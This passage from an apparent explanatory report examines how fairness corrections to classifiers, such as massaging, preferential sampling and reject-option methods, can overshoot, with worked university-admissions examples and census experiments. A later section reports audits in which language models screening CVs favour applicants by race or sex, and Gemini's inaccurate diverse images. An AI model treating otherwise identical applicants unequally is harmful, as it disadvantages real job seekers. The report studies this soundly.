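*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) traces the conditional approach to a 2021 paper by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who wanted a measure consistent with the standards of the European Court of Justice. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) explains that European courts may accept a difference in treatment if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A conditional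 measure can show a court how much of a disparity remains once the court accepts a given explanation.

### Several explanations and small groups

Pay usually depends on more than one legitimate factor. The direct solution is to compare people who match on all of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with five values each make 3,125 combinations. Žliobaitė and colleagues used a sample of the Adult data with 15,696 people, which would average about five people per combination. Many combinations would contain only men or only women, so the formulas would lack a rate for the other sex.

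Splitting the data too finely can hide discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues noted that if every person is unique, there is nobody to compare them with and no discrimination to observe. With pooled rates, each person's reference rate is then their own result, so the explained part equals the whole gap.

Gaps between small groups can also be large by chance. If a programme accepts both men and women with a probability of 30%, and ten of each apply, their acceptance rates will typically differ by around 20 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, they will typically differ by around two. Grazioso and colleagues noted that earlier work on subgroups gave less weight to small ones for this reason. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposed using different statistical tests for large and small groups, and calculating the smallest disparity that could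 be detected in a group of a given size. An auditor can then distinguish a group with no sign of bias from one that is too small to judge.

Žliobaitė and colleagues instead sorted people in the Adult data into between 5 and 16 clusters with similar characteristics. They left sex and income out of the sorting, along with relationship, marital status and occupation, which were closely related to sex. Larger clusters make rates more reliable, but the people in them are less alike. If one cluster contains everyone who works 40 hours or more a week, the men in it may still work longer than the women. The formulas would count the effect of those extra hours as unexplained, and removing it would overcorrect.

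Regression does not need exact matches because it assumes how each factor affects the outcome. Ferrara described a more flexible method for ranked lists, called CONDOR. It removes the parts of the ranking and the sensitive attribute that the legitimate factors can predict, then tests whether the remaining parts are related. This lets an auditor look for remaining bias without knowing how the ranking system works.

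Adding factors does not always make the explained part larger. Kitagawa warned of this in 1955, in a passage quoted in an earlier version of Oaxaca and Sierminska's *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (2023). If women work fewer hours but have more education, adding education to an analysis of hours may reduce the explained part, because education alone would predict higher pay for women. Dividing the unexplained part among the factors is also hard. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) discusses one reason. For a factor made of categories, such as level of education, the share assigned to it can depend on which category the analyst treats as the baseline, although the total unexplained part stays the same.

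Finally, the unexplained part includes the effects of unrecorded legitimate factors. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which used the Oaxaca–Blinder method to study ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, interprets the unexplained part as a mixture of unobserved factors and differences in how recorded ones affect each group. The Adult data record age and education but not years of work experience. If men in such data have more experience than women of the same age and education, part of D_bad reflects experience, and removing all of D_bad will overcorrect even after allowing for hours worked.

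## Correction algorithms that overshoot and algorithms that do not

A classifier trained on biased decisions tends to repeat the bias. To correct this, many early methods altered the training records before training the classifier in the usual way. Whether such a method overshoots depends on which records it alters and how many.

### A model of biased decisions

Žliobaitė and colleagues built their methods on the same model of bias that justifies the midpoint rate, drawing on research into unconscious discrimination. If r is a candidate's merit score, b is the fixed bonus for men and penalty for women, and θ is the threshold, the rules are:

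Men: accept if r + b > θ

Women: accept if r − b > θ

In the paper's simulated university, test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Without bias, medicine would accept everyone who scores above 80. With a bias of 5 points, men need more than 75 and women more than 85, which gives the acceptance rates in the paper's second example, 25% for men and 15% for women. The bias changes the outcome only for men who score 76 to 80, who get in because of it, and women who score 81 to 85, who are left out because of it.

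If bias works like this, a correction should change the decisions nearest the threshold. Those decisions are also easier to find under this model, because a fixed penalty does not change the order of candidates of the same sex. Ranking the rejected women by their chances under the biased committee therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their objective scores.

This link no longer holds when bias varies from person to person. A committee that marks down mothers but not other women could push some strong candidates far below the threshold, where these methods would miss them. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, still assumed a fixed bias for a later method but acknowledged that real bias can vary.

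### Deleting the sensitive attribute

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier without the sensitive attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this on simulated applications to two programmes, both of which required men to score above 65 and women above 75. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, using only each applicant's programme and test score. The tree still disadvantaged women whenever choice of programme depended on sex.

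For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men choose medicine, while the rest choose computer science. Among applicants who scored 66 to 75, the men were admitted and the women were not. Women make up four-fifths of these borderline applicants in medicine but only one-fifth in computer science. A classifier that is not given applicants' sex therefore makes the fewest errors by rejecting all of them in medicine and accepting all of them in computer science. The pass mark becomes 75 in medicine and 65 in computer science, and the classifier accepts 27% of women and 33% of men.

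Men and women in the same programme now receive the same treatment, but medicine has become harder to enter because women apply there. Training has created redlining that was absent from the original decisions. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this kind of effect induced discrimination, meaning a change in the influence of attributes associated with the sensitive one. An earlier version of their work, *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning*, found that leading methods for making classifiers fair can cause it too.

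In real data, the effect of deleting sex depends on how much the other attributes reveal about it. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the Adult data and found that the share of men predicted to have high incomes exceeded the share of women by 16.48 percentage points when the tree used sex and by 16.65 points when it did not. In the Dutch census of 2001, where few attributes are closely related to sex, deleting sex cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Also deleting the attributes most closely related to sex tended to reduce the gap further but made the predictions less accurate.

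### Global massaging and preferential sampling

Kamiran and Calders developed two methods that use sex to alter the training records. *Massaging* changes some of the recorded outcomes. It relies on a ranker, a classifier that estimates each person's probability of acceptance. The ranker lists the rejected women from most to least likely to succeed and the accepted men from least to most likely. Massaging then relabels people from the top of both lists, one woman as accepted for each man as rejected, until the overall rates match. The number of pairs is:

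M = D_all × (number of women × number of men) / total number of people

In their illustration, five men and five women apply for jobs, and four men and two women succeed. The gap in success rates is 40 percentage points, so M, the number of pairs to relabel, is 0.4 × 25 / 10 = 1. The method relabels the rejected woman with the highest estimated probability of success, 40%, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69%.

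The table in their illustration also lists the type of job, which the calculation ignores. The relabelled man had applied for a healthcare job. Before the correction, he and the only woman who applied for one had succeeded, and the other man had failed. After it, only the woman succeeds. The relabelled woman had applied for a job in education, where all three applicants were women and had failed. Ten people are too few to show whether there was bias, but men did not do better than women in any type of job for which both had applied.

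*Preferential sampling* keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how often each record appears. Near the threshold, it deletes rejected women and accepted men, and duplicates accepted women and rejected men. A related method, reweighing, gives records different weights instead. In the ten-person example, each accepted woman counts as 1.5 people and each accepted man as 0.75.

All three methods are global corrections, because they aim at equal rates for men and women as a whole.

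### The local versions

Žliobaitė and colleagues adapted massaging and preferential sampling to preserve the explained part of the gap. *Local massaging* splits the records by the explanatory attribute, such as choice of programme. Within each programme, it trains a ranker, ranks men and women separately, and relabels enough of each to bring both to the reference acceptance rate. The number relabelled for each sex is its number of applicants to the programme multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the reference rate.

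In the second example, the reference rates are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, and every group's acceptance rate is five percentage points from the reference rate. Local massaging relabels 40 of the 800 women in medicine as accepted (800 × 0.05) and 10 of the 200 men as rejected. In computer science, it relabels 10 women as accepted and 40 men as rejected.

Global massaging would relabel 110 women and 110 men, because 0.22 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 is 110. If test scores are evenly spread and the ranker correctly orders people by their distance from the pass mark, the two methods give these results:

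| Group | Applicants | Accepted originally | After local massaging | After global massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 160 (20%) | 208 (26%) |
| Men, medicine | 200 | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) | 28 (14%) |
| Women, computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 80 (40%) | 92 (46%) |
| Men, computer science | 800 | 360 (45%) | 320 (40%) | 272 (34%) |
| All women | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 240 (24%) | 300 (30%) |
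| All men | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 360 (36%) | 300 (30%) |

Under these conditions, local massaging relabels exactly the people whose outcomes the bias changed. In medicine, these are the women who scored 81 to 85 and the men who scored 76 to 80. Global massaging relabels these people and then others, until a woman needs 75 to enter medicine and a man needs 87.

A classifier trained on these records may not reproduce them. Kamiran and Calders preferred a classifier that does not use sex when it makes decisions, partly because its owner may be legally accountable for them. If such a classifier uses only programme and test score, it cannot require higher scores from men than from women within a programme. It would again apply the majority decision among borderline applicants to all of them, this time accepting them in medicine and rejecting them in computer science. Medicine would then accept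 26% of its applicants instead of the fair 20%, and computer science 34% instead of 40%. The overshoot would be redlining against the programme that men prefer. In the Adult data, where the value "husband" identifies many of the men, a classifier could be stricter with men even without using sex as an input.

*Local preferential sampling* deletes and duplicates records within each programme, but its published steps delete and duplicate only half the required number, apparently by mistake. In medicine, they add 20 accepted women and remove 20 rejected ones, which raises women's acceptance rate to 17.5%. Men's rate falls only to 22.5%, so half the gap remains. Raising women's rate to 20% requires adding 40 accepted women and removing 40 rejected ones. The small gaps in the paper's experiments suggest that its software used the full numbers.

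The published steps for both local methods are also written as if every programme favours men. If a programme accepted 30% of women and 20% of men, following the local massaging steps literally would raise women's rate to 35% and cut men's to 15%. Anyone using these methods should therefore check which sex has the higher acceptance rate in each programme.

### Tests on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the methods on their sample of the Adult data and on 60,420 people from the 2001 Dutch census. The classifiers were decision trees that predicted high or low income in the Adult data, and a high- or low-income occupation in the Dutch data. They were tested with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and, for each part, tests a classifier trained on the other nine. The researchers treated each of the other attributes in turn as the explanation and measured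 how much of the gap in the predictions that attribute left unexplained.

On the Adult data, global massaging reduced the total gap to zero but reversed the unexplained gap, leaving men worse off than comparable women. The reversal was especially large when marital status was the explanation and smaller when working hours or age was. On the Dutch data, both global methods overshot when education was the explanation.

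Part of this result is arithmetic, because once the total gap is zero, the attributes that explain the most of the original gap must show the largest reversals. The experiment also shows that decision trees trained on altered records apply the correction to people who were not in the training data.

The local methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero on the Adult data for almost every attribute, except when local massaging used family relationship as the explanation. The methods did less well on the Dutch data, where Kamiran and colleagues later put the remaining gap at around 10%. Žliobaitė and colleagues attributed this to the weak links between sex and the other Dutch attributes, because they had designed the methods for strong links that cause redlining. Weak links make the methods less necessary there, but they don't explain why a gap remains. The corrected training records should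 contain no unexplained gap, so it probably arises when the tree learns from them.

The 2011 paper nevertheless concluded that the local methods remove "exactly the bad discrimination". The 2013 version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, softens this to "almost exclusively".

Local correction reduced accuracy by at most 5%. The test compared predictions with the original outcomes, including any unfair ones, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more mistakes. In the university example, a classifier that always matched an unbiased committee's decisions would differ from the records in 100 of 2,000 cases and score only 95%, despite making no mistakes. A classifier that reproduced the globally massaged records would differ in 220 cases and score 89%.

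Kamiran and Calders proved a general version of this trade-off. If a classifier that matches the records perfectly must keep the same number of acceptances, and the two groups are equal in size, each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by at least half a point. Real classifiers can lose less accuracy, because the methods change their least certain decisions. In one test on the Adult data, global preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's total gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) reported that the local methods were more accurate than the global ones. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the local methods leave part of the gap in place.

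A final experiment allowed for several explanations at once by comparing people within clusters of similar individuals. The global methods again overshot, while the local methods left almost no unexplained gap. But a cluster mixes many attributes, so the lawyers or experts who are supposed to approve each explanation would struggle to say what they were approving. The clustering also left out occupation, which many employers would regard as a reason for different pay.

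### When the assumptions fail

The local methods assume that the law or outside experts choose the attributes. If the employer or lender chooses them instead, it can pick attributes that make its own bias look legitimate. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that conditional statistical parity gives decision-makers a way to "game the system". In that case, local massaging would preserve the gap that the chosen attributes explain, even if the explanation is poor.

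Žliobaitė and colleagues also assumed that the historical decisions contain direct discrimination but no redlining. Kamiran and Žliobaitė described how an admissions committee could violate this assumption. If the committee knows that women prefer medicine, it can make medicine harder to enter without looking at any applicant's sex.

Suppose a fair university would accept 30% of applicants to each programme, but this one accepts 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science to favour men. With the usual applications, 24% of women and 36% of men get in. Men and women in the same programme have equal rates, so the formulas count the whole gap as explained and local massaging changes nothing. Global massaging would equalise the overall rates, but only by putting men 12 points behind in each programme. Neither method restores the fair rate of 30% in both programmes. Restoring it requires evidence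 about why the programmes' standards differ, which acceptance rates do not provide.

The methods also handle only one sensitive attribute with two values. With three ethnic groups, each programme has three acceptance rates, and the analyst must decide again how to set a reference rate. Correcting for sex may leave a racial gap in place or widen it, for example if most of the relabelled women are white. The test that Grazioso and colleagues designed for more than two groups can reveal a remaining gap, but it does not identify which decisions to change.

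### Later methods

Kamiran and colleagues developed a method that changes the classifier's uncertain decisions instead of the training records. The user sets a limit between 50% and 100%. At a limit of 60%, the method accepts every woman whose estimated probability of acceptance is between 40% and 60%, and rejects every man in the same range. It would therefore accept a woman at 45% and reject a man at 55%. Outside that range, the usual decision stands. The method needs each person's sex at the time of the decision, a requirement that Kamiran and Calders had tried to avoid.

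A single trained classifier can handle every explanatory attribute, while the 2011 methods need a new classifier for each one. In tests on the Adult and Dutch data, the method brought the unexplained gap close to zero for the attributes that Kamiran and colleagues considered reasonable explanations. It was slightly less accurate than the local methods on the Dutch data but left a smaller unexplained gap.

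This method can still overshoot. Kamiran and colleagues reported that raising the limit first removes the unexplained part of the gap and then the explained part, until the overall rates are equal. They presented this as an advantage because the same method can either remove only the unexplained gap or equalize the overall rates. But if the explanation is legitimate, removing any of the explained part is overshoot. To avoid this, a user must measure the unexplained gap and stop raising the limit when it reaches zero.

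One variant checks individual cases. When a decision about a woman is uncertain, it finds the most similar men and gives her the outcome that most of them received. It treats uncertain decisions about men the same way, using the most similar women. This is closer to the local approach because it compares similar people, although the result depends on which attributes define similarity.

Kamiran and colleagues also tested accuracy on records that were less biased than the training records. They trained classifiers on the 1971 Dutch census and tested them on the 2001 census, when the gap between men and women in economic status was less than half as large. As they strengthened the correction, accuracy rose until the gap in predictions fell to about 20 points, and then declined. A correction that appears to reduce accuracy on old records may therefore improve it on newer ones.

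Researchers are still developing methods that alter the training data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) sets out a framework for comparing such methods and still cites Kamiran and Calders' work. *CausalPre* (2025) continues the idea of allowing only some explanations by distinguishing attributes that may influence a decision from those that may not. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) handles data with inadequate recorded attributes by using a hidden attribute learned from the data.

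The 2026 paper's measure of discrimination is zero when there is none and rises as treatment becomes less equal, whichever group is worse off. It therefore counts an overshoot as discrimination, but the score alone cannot show whether a correction was too small or too large.

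## Later tests of who loses when a model is corrected

Žliobaitė and colleagues could detect overcorrection because they compared men and women with the same value of an explanatory attribute, such as working hours. Many later studies report only the results for each group as a whole, which show who loses from a correction but not whether the loss is unfair.

### Eight correction methods

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight correction methods on the Adult records and four other datasets, which cover criminal defendants, credit applicants, bank customers and medical patients. They combined datasets, sensitive attributes and types of classifier into 44 tasks, 32 with one sensitive attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times per task and compared each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members who receive a favourable prediction,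 with and without the correction.

Depending on the method, the privileged group's selection rate showed a "large" decrease in 31.3% to 62.5% of the 32 single-attribute tasks, and the unprivileged group's rate showed a "large" increase in 37.5% to 84.4%. "Large" here describes how consistent a change was over repeated runs, not how many people it affected. For example, the FairMask method lowered the privileged group's rate by only 1.5 percentage points on average, yet the decrease was "large" in 31.3% of tasks.

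Reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's method of giving records different weights, had a larger effect. On average, it lowered the privileged group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the unprivileged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

Chen and colleagues pooled their results across datasets, so they give no separate figures for men and women in the Adult data. The recorded incomes suggest how large the changes would have to be. For men and women to receive favourable predictions at the same rate, with the overall rate kept at the recorded 23.9%, men's rate would have to fall from 30.4% to 23.9% and women's would have to rise from 10.9%. Women's rate would change twice as much because the dataset contains twice as many men.

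The pattern was similar when the researchers divided people into four groups by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. Seven of the methods could handle this, which gave 84 combinations of method and task. The most favoured group's selection rate fell significantly in 41 combinations and rose in 15, while the least favoured group's rose in 57 and fell in 4.

### Why a loss is not yet an overshoot

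Chen and colleagues describe these results as a "zero-sum" trade-off between groups. But a group that was unfairly favoured should lose something when the treatment becomes fair. In the earlier example of a university that favours men, local massaging lowers men's admission rate from 41% to 36% and global massaging lowers it to 30%. A study that records only group totals would report a loss for men in both cases, although only global massaging lowers their rate too far.

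A researcher could tell the two apart in the Adult data by comparing men's and women's selection rates within each band of working hours, before and after the correction. The correction has overshot if men were selected more often than women with similar hours before the correction and less often after it.

In one comparison that comes closer to this, Chen and colleagues measured each group's *true positive rate*, the share of people with a favourable outcome in the records who also receive a favourable prediction. Before correction, this rate averaged 70.4% for privileged groups and 60.5% for unprivileged ones. After reweighing, unprivileged groups had the higher average, at 66.1% compared with 64.6%. FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic records and removes labels it identifies as biased, had a similar effect, with averages of 68.7% for unprivileged groups and 66.9% for privileged ones.

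These reversals are only weak evidence of overshoot. If past decisions favoured the privileged group, some of its members have favourable records they would not have earned under fair treatment, so a lower true positive rate for that group may be appropriate. The averages also combine datasets with very different favourable outcomes, from having a high income to not reoffending.

### Correcting only the unprivileged group

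Chen and colleagues also looked for a way to help one group without taking anything from the other. They applied MirrorFair, which they considered the best available method, only to the unprivileged group. Compared with the full method, this gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower rate in one. The unprivileged group did about equally well under both versions, and accuracy was similar in 28 tasks. The drawbacks were a wider gap between the groups in 16 tasks and a larger rise in the overall selection rate, 3.3 points against 2.3 for the full method.

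A one-sided correction can still overshoot, because overshoot depends on how comparable people fare relative to each other. For example, the university that treats men and women alike admits 24% of women and 36% of men. It could equalise these overall rates by raising women's admission rate by 12 points in each programme, to 32% in medicine and 52% in computer science. No man would lose a place, but men's admission rate would be 12 points below that of women in the same programme. The university would also need 120 more places, or it would have to turn away other applicants.

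Another method in the study, much like this example, lowers the threshold for the unprivileged group until both groups have the same selection rate, without changing the privileged group's predictions. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means making groups more equal by worsening outcomes for some or all people, without helping those who were worse off. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of image and language models in which corrections did this. Some corrections made predictions less accurate for every group, and others harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off one.

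Levelling down and overshoot can occur separately or together. The table shows four ways to correct admissions at the university that favours men. Before correction, medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men.

| Correction | Women's rates (medicine, computer science) | Men's rates (medicine, computer science) | Levelling down? | Overshoot? |
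|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise women's rates by 10 points | 25%, 45% | 25%, 45% | No | No |
| Cut men's rates by 10 points | 15%, 35% | 15%, 35% | Yes | No |
| Raise women's rates by 22 points | 37%, 57% | 25%, 45% | No | Yes |
| Cut men's rates by 22 points | 15%, 35% | 3%, 23% | Yes | Yes |

The 10-point changes equalise the rates within each programme. Both 22-point changes equalise the university's overall rates but leave men 12 points behind women in the same programme.

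Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation toward Fairness without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, proposed a test for levelling down in image models. A correction passes if its predictions for each group are at least as accurate as those of a well-tuned ordinary model. They distinguished corrections that pass from those that help one group while harming the other and those that harm both. Most specialised fairness methods did not clearly outperform the ordinary model, while a simpler approach, training on varied versions of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

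This test suits tasks where the recorded answers are reliable, such as whether a person in a photograph has wavy hair. It can mislead when the recorded answers are biased decisions. In the university example, a correction that removes only discrimination matches 95% of the old decisions for each sex, so the test would classify it as harmful to both.

### Losses that fall on the wrong individuals

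Group averages can also hide which members of a group gain or lose. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) studied methods that use sex during training but not when making decisions, the kind Kamiran and Calders preferred.

Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with invented hiring data that recorded work experience and hair length, which was irrelevant to the job. The women had less experience on average and longer hair. A classifier trained to hire men and women at similar rates could not use sex directly, so it favoured long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an uncorrected classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the uncorrected one would have rejected.

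This can be worse for individuals than an open preference. Suppose differences in experience put women's hiring rate 12 points below men's, and that 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair. An employer who favoured women openly would need to give them a 12-point advantage to equalise the rates. An employer who favoured long hair would need to give it a 20-point advantage, because the shares of women and men who have it differ by only 60 points (0.6 × 20 = 12). The average overshoot between the sexes would still be 12 points, but the one woman in five with short hair would be 20 points behind a long-haired man with the same experience.

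Lipton and colleagues concluded that a decision-maker who wants equal rates can achieve them with less loss of accuracy by using group membership openly. This also preserves the ranking of candidates within each group. Their conclusion does not settle whether the law permits it.

### A correction that favoured the group already ahead

A correction can also help the wrong group. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the early-warning systems colleges use to predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisors can help them. They built a model of such a system from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario, Canada, then applied six corrections to its predictions. Before the corrections, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students.

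Two of the six corrections widened this gap. One was the reject-option method by Kamiran and colleagues, which changes uncertain predictions in favour of a disadvantaged group. The user has to specify that group, and McConvey and colleagues' version used the smallest, which was international students. International students' rate of predicted success rose to 92.1%, while the domestic rate fell to 71.3%. The other method also used group size to identify the disadvantaged group. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their rate to 95.6%.

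The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as the disadvantaged one. The reject-option method narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, so its earlier failure came from the choice of group. The other method changed no predictions.

In this setting, a "favourable" prediction is not always good for the student, because advisors contact only students whom the system flags as at risk. Under the second method, the share of unsuccessful international students predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. Advisors would not have offered these students help, so the correction could have harmed them even though it favoured international students in the statistics.

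A third method, which aimed to predict success for half of each group, came closer to the overshoot described in this report. The model originally predicted success for 98.1% of the international students who succeeded and 92.1% of the domestic students who did. After the correction, those figures fell to 50.0% and 62.9%. Bringing the groups' overall rates of predicted success close together had made the model less likely to identify successful international students than successful domestic ones. The correction would also have flagged about half of all students, far more than advisors could help.

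### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers increasingly use language models, the type of program behind chatbots, to screen job applications. Researchers test these models for bias by submitting the same CV under different names, so differences in qualifications or experience cannot explain a consistent difference in results. These audits therefore measure unequal treatment more directly than studies of group totals do.

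Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. On sex, the 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

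These gaps are similar in size to those among human recruiters. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US companies that found a 1.6-point advantage for White names. They also found that the gaps did not always favor the same group, and that GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Larger gaps can appear when the task is more realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covered hiring and other decisions, reported 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities.

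*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". With identical wording on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. A model might therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay.

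*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without them. Some models gave both men and women lower scores when a name was present, and others gave both higher scores. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models used to retrieve suitable CVs could react as strongly to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes that signalled race or gender. Some apparent bias may therefore come from a general sensitivity to small changes, although this would not easily explain why many models show bias in the same direction.

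### Whether fairness training causes these gaps

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a stage called post-training. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed a preference for White and male names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also suggests overcorrection as a possible explanation, and notes that a clean test would compare a model before and after post-training.

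Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared how ten models chose between two applicants before and after post-training. Post-training made the models about 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely, on average, to choose Black and female applicants, but a few models accounted for much of the change. Gemma 3's gap against Black applicants fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, while Granite 4 went from a gap of 6.5 points against them to 1.0 point in their favour. For these models, post-training mostly removed a bias instead of reversing it, and without them the average shift by race was close to zero.

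The clearest case of a growing preference was Nemotron Nano 3, whose advantage for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. The model already favoured women before post-training, so the increase was not an overcorrection of a bias against them. Post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overprotect disadvantaged groups. Because models learn many things at once in post-training, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training for fairness.

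Studies of other tasks have not established the cause either. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of one model, OLMo 3, to write stories about workers whose sex the prompt did not state. Each stage of post-training increased the odds that the worker would be a woman, and the final odds were 3.14 times those of the original model. The examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female than male words, a difference the researchers considered too small to explain the shift. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found only modest changes in stereotyped preferences after post-training, and their direction varied by model and type of bias.

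The audits are therefore good evidence that some models treat otherwise identical applicants differently, often favouring women and Black applicants. They do not show that a fairness correction caused this, or that such a correction ignored a legitimate explanation.

Image generators offer a looser comparison. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after the program depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse. Google said that its efforts to show a range of people had not accounted for cases where a range was wrong. Gemini ignored relevant information, as an overshooting correction does, but an inaccurate picture does not deny a real person a job or a loan. *Who Should Be Generated?* also points out that an invented character has no correct demographic identity unless the task calls for one, as historical reconstruction may.

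## Why the overshoot counts as a harm

Men lose places under most corrections of a process that favoured them, and some of that loss is fair. To show that the overshoot harms men, one must first exclude the fair part of the loss.

### Dividing a man's loss

At the university that favours men, a man who applies to medicine has a 25% chance of admission. If the committees treated the sexes alike, he would have a 20% chance. If the university instead forces the overall rates for men and women to 30% by equal shifts, his chance falls to 14%. Of the 11 points he loses, five were an unfair advantage. The other six are a new disadvantage, because they take him below the rate that equal treatment would give him. The loss divides the same way in computer science:

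| Programme | Men admitted with bias | With equal treatment | With equal totals | Unfair advantage lost | New disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (200 men) | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) | 28 (14%) | 10 places | 12 places |
| Computer science (800 men) | 360 (45%) | 320 (40%) | 272 (34%) | 40 places | 48 places |

The overshoot excludes men who gained nothing from the committee's bias. In the simulation, an unbiased medical committee would admit everyone who scored above 80, so equal treatment removes only the men who scored 76 to 80. Requiring equal totals also shuts out men who scored 81 to 86, who would get in with or without the bias.

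Equal treatment admits the women who scored 81 to 85. The extra step also admits those who scored 75 to 80, whom an unbiased committee would have turned down. Across both programmes, the extra step moves 60 places from men to women, although the bias had not changed the outcome for any of these applicants.

The size of each part depends on the reference rate. If the committee judged men correctly and only marked women down, the fair rate was 25%, not 20%, and all 11 points are a new disadvantage. If it judged women correctly and only favoured men, the fair rate was 15%, and the new disadvantage is one point. In either case, a man ends up with a chance 12 points lower than a woman applying to the same programme. His complaint is therefore stronger if it rests on that comparison than on an estimate of what he lost.

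### The choice of baseline

Whether a loss is a harm depends on what it is compared with. The man in medicine is 11 points worse off than he was under the old system, 6 points worse off than he would be under an unbiased committee, and 12 points behind a woman who applies now.

The old system is a poor baseline because losing any unfair advantage would then count as a harm. Comparing men with women is limited in a different way, because it can show a disadvantage even when no man has lost anything. If the university reached equal totals only by adding places for women, a man could complain of unequal treatment but not of a loss.

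Philosophers' definitions of discrimination allow such a complaint. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) describes the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account, which requires only that one person fare worse than another, real or hypothetical, because of a perceived difference between them.

An unbiased committee is the natural baseline for judging a committee, but this baseline takes the rest of society as given. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* objects to a similar baseline in the US debate over race, that of race neutrality, and argues that calling affirmative action a "preference" relies on a contestable factual claim. SFFA is the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

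That criticism applies to the first five points of the man's loss, because taking them away favours women only if one treats the biased process as neutral. The other six points are a preference for women unless the unbiased process was itself unfair, perhaps because the test scores or the choice of programme reflected earlier injustice. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants had better credentials only because they had not faced the obstacles that black applicants had. Similarly, a man's score of 86 and a woman's score of 75 might represent the same ability and effort. This cannot happen in the simulation, where men and women are equally capable and score equally well by assumption, but real data may not meet that assumption.

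The claim that the overshoot harms men therefore depends on whether the explanatory attribute is a fair reason for different outcomes. The claim weakens to the extent that the attribute is itself a product of injustice.

### Arguments that the new disadvantage is a wrong

People can suffer a loss without being wronged, as when a better candidate gets the job they wanted. There are several arguments for counting the six points as a wrong as well as a loss.

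The most familiar reason is that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. This principle settles little until the decision-maker has chosen which differences count, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. An employer that pays more for longer hours accepts that hours are a reason for different pay, so it cannot easily deny that a man and a woman who both work 40 hours have the same claim to pay. Even if the employer pays for hours only as an incentive, and not because anyone deserves more for working longer, it would still need a reason to give men a weaker incentive than women.

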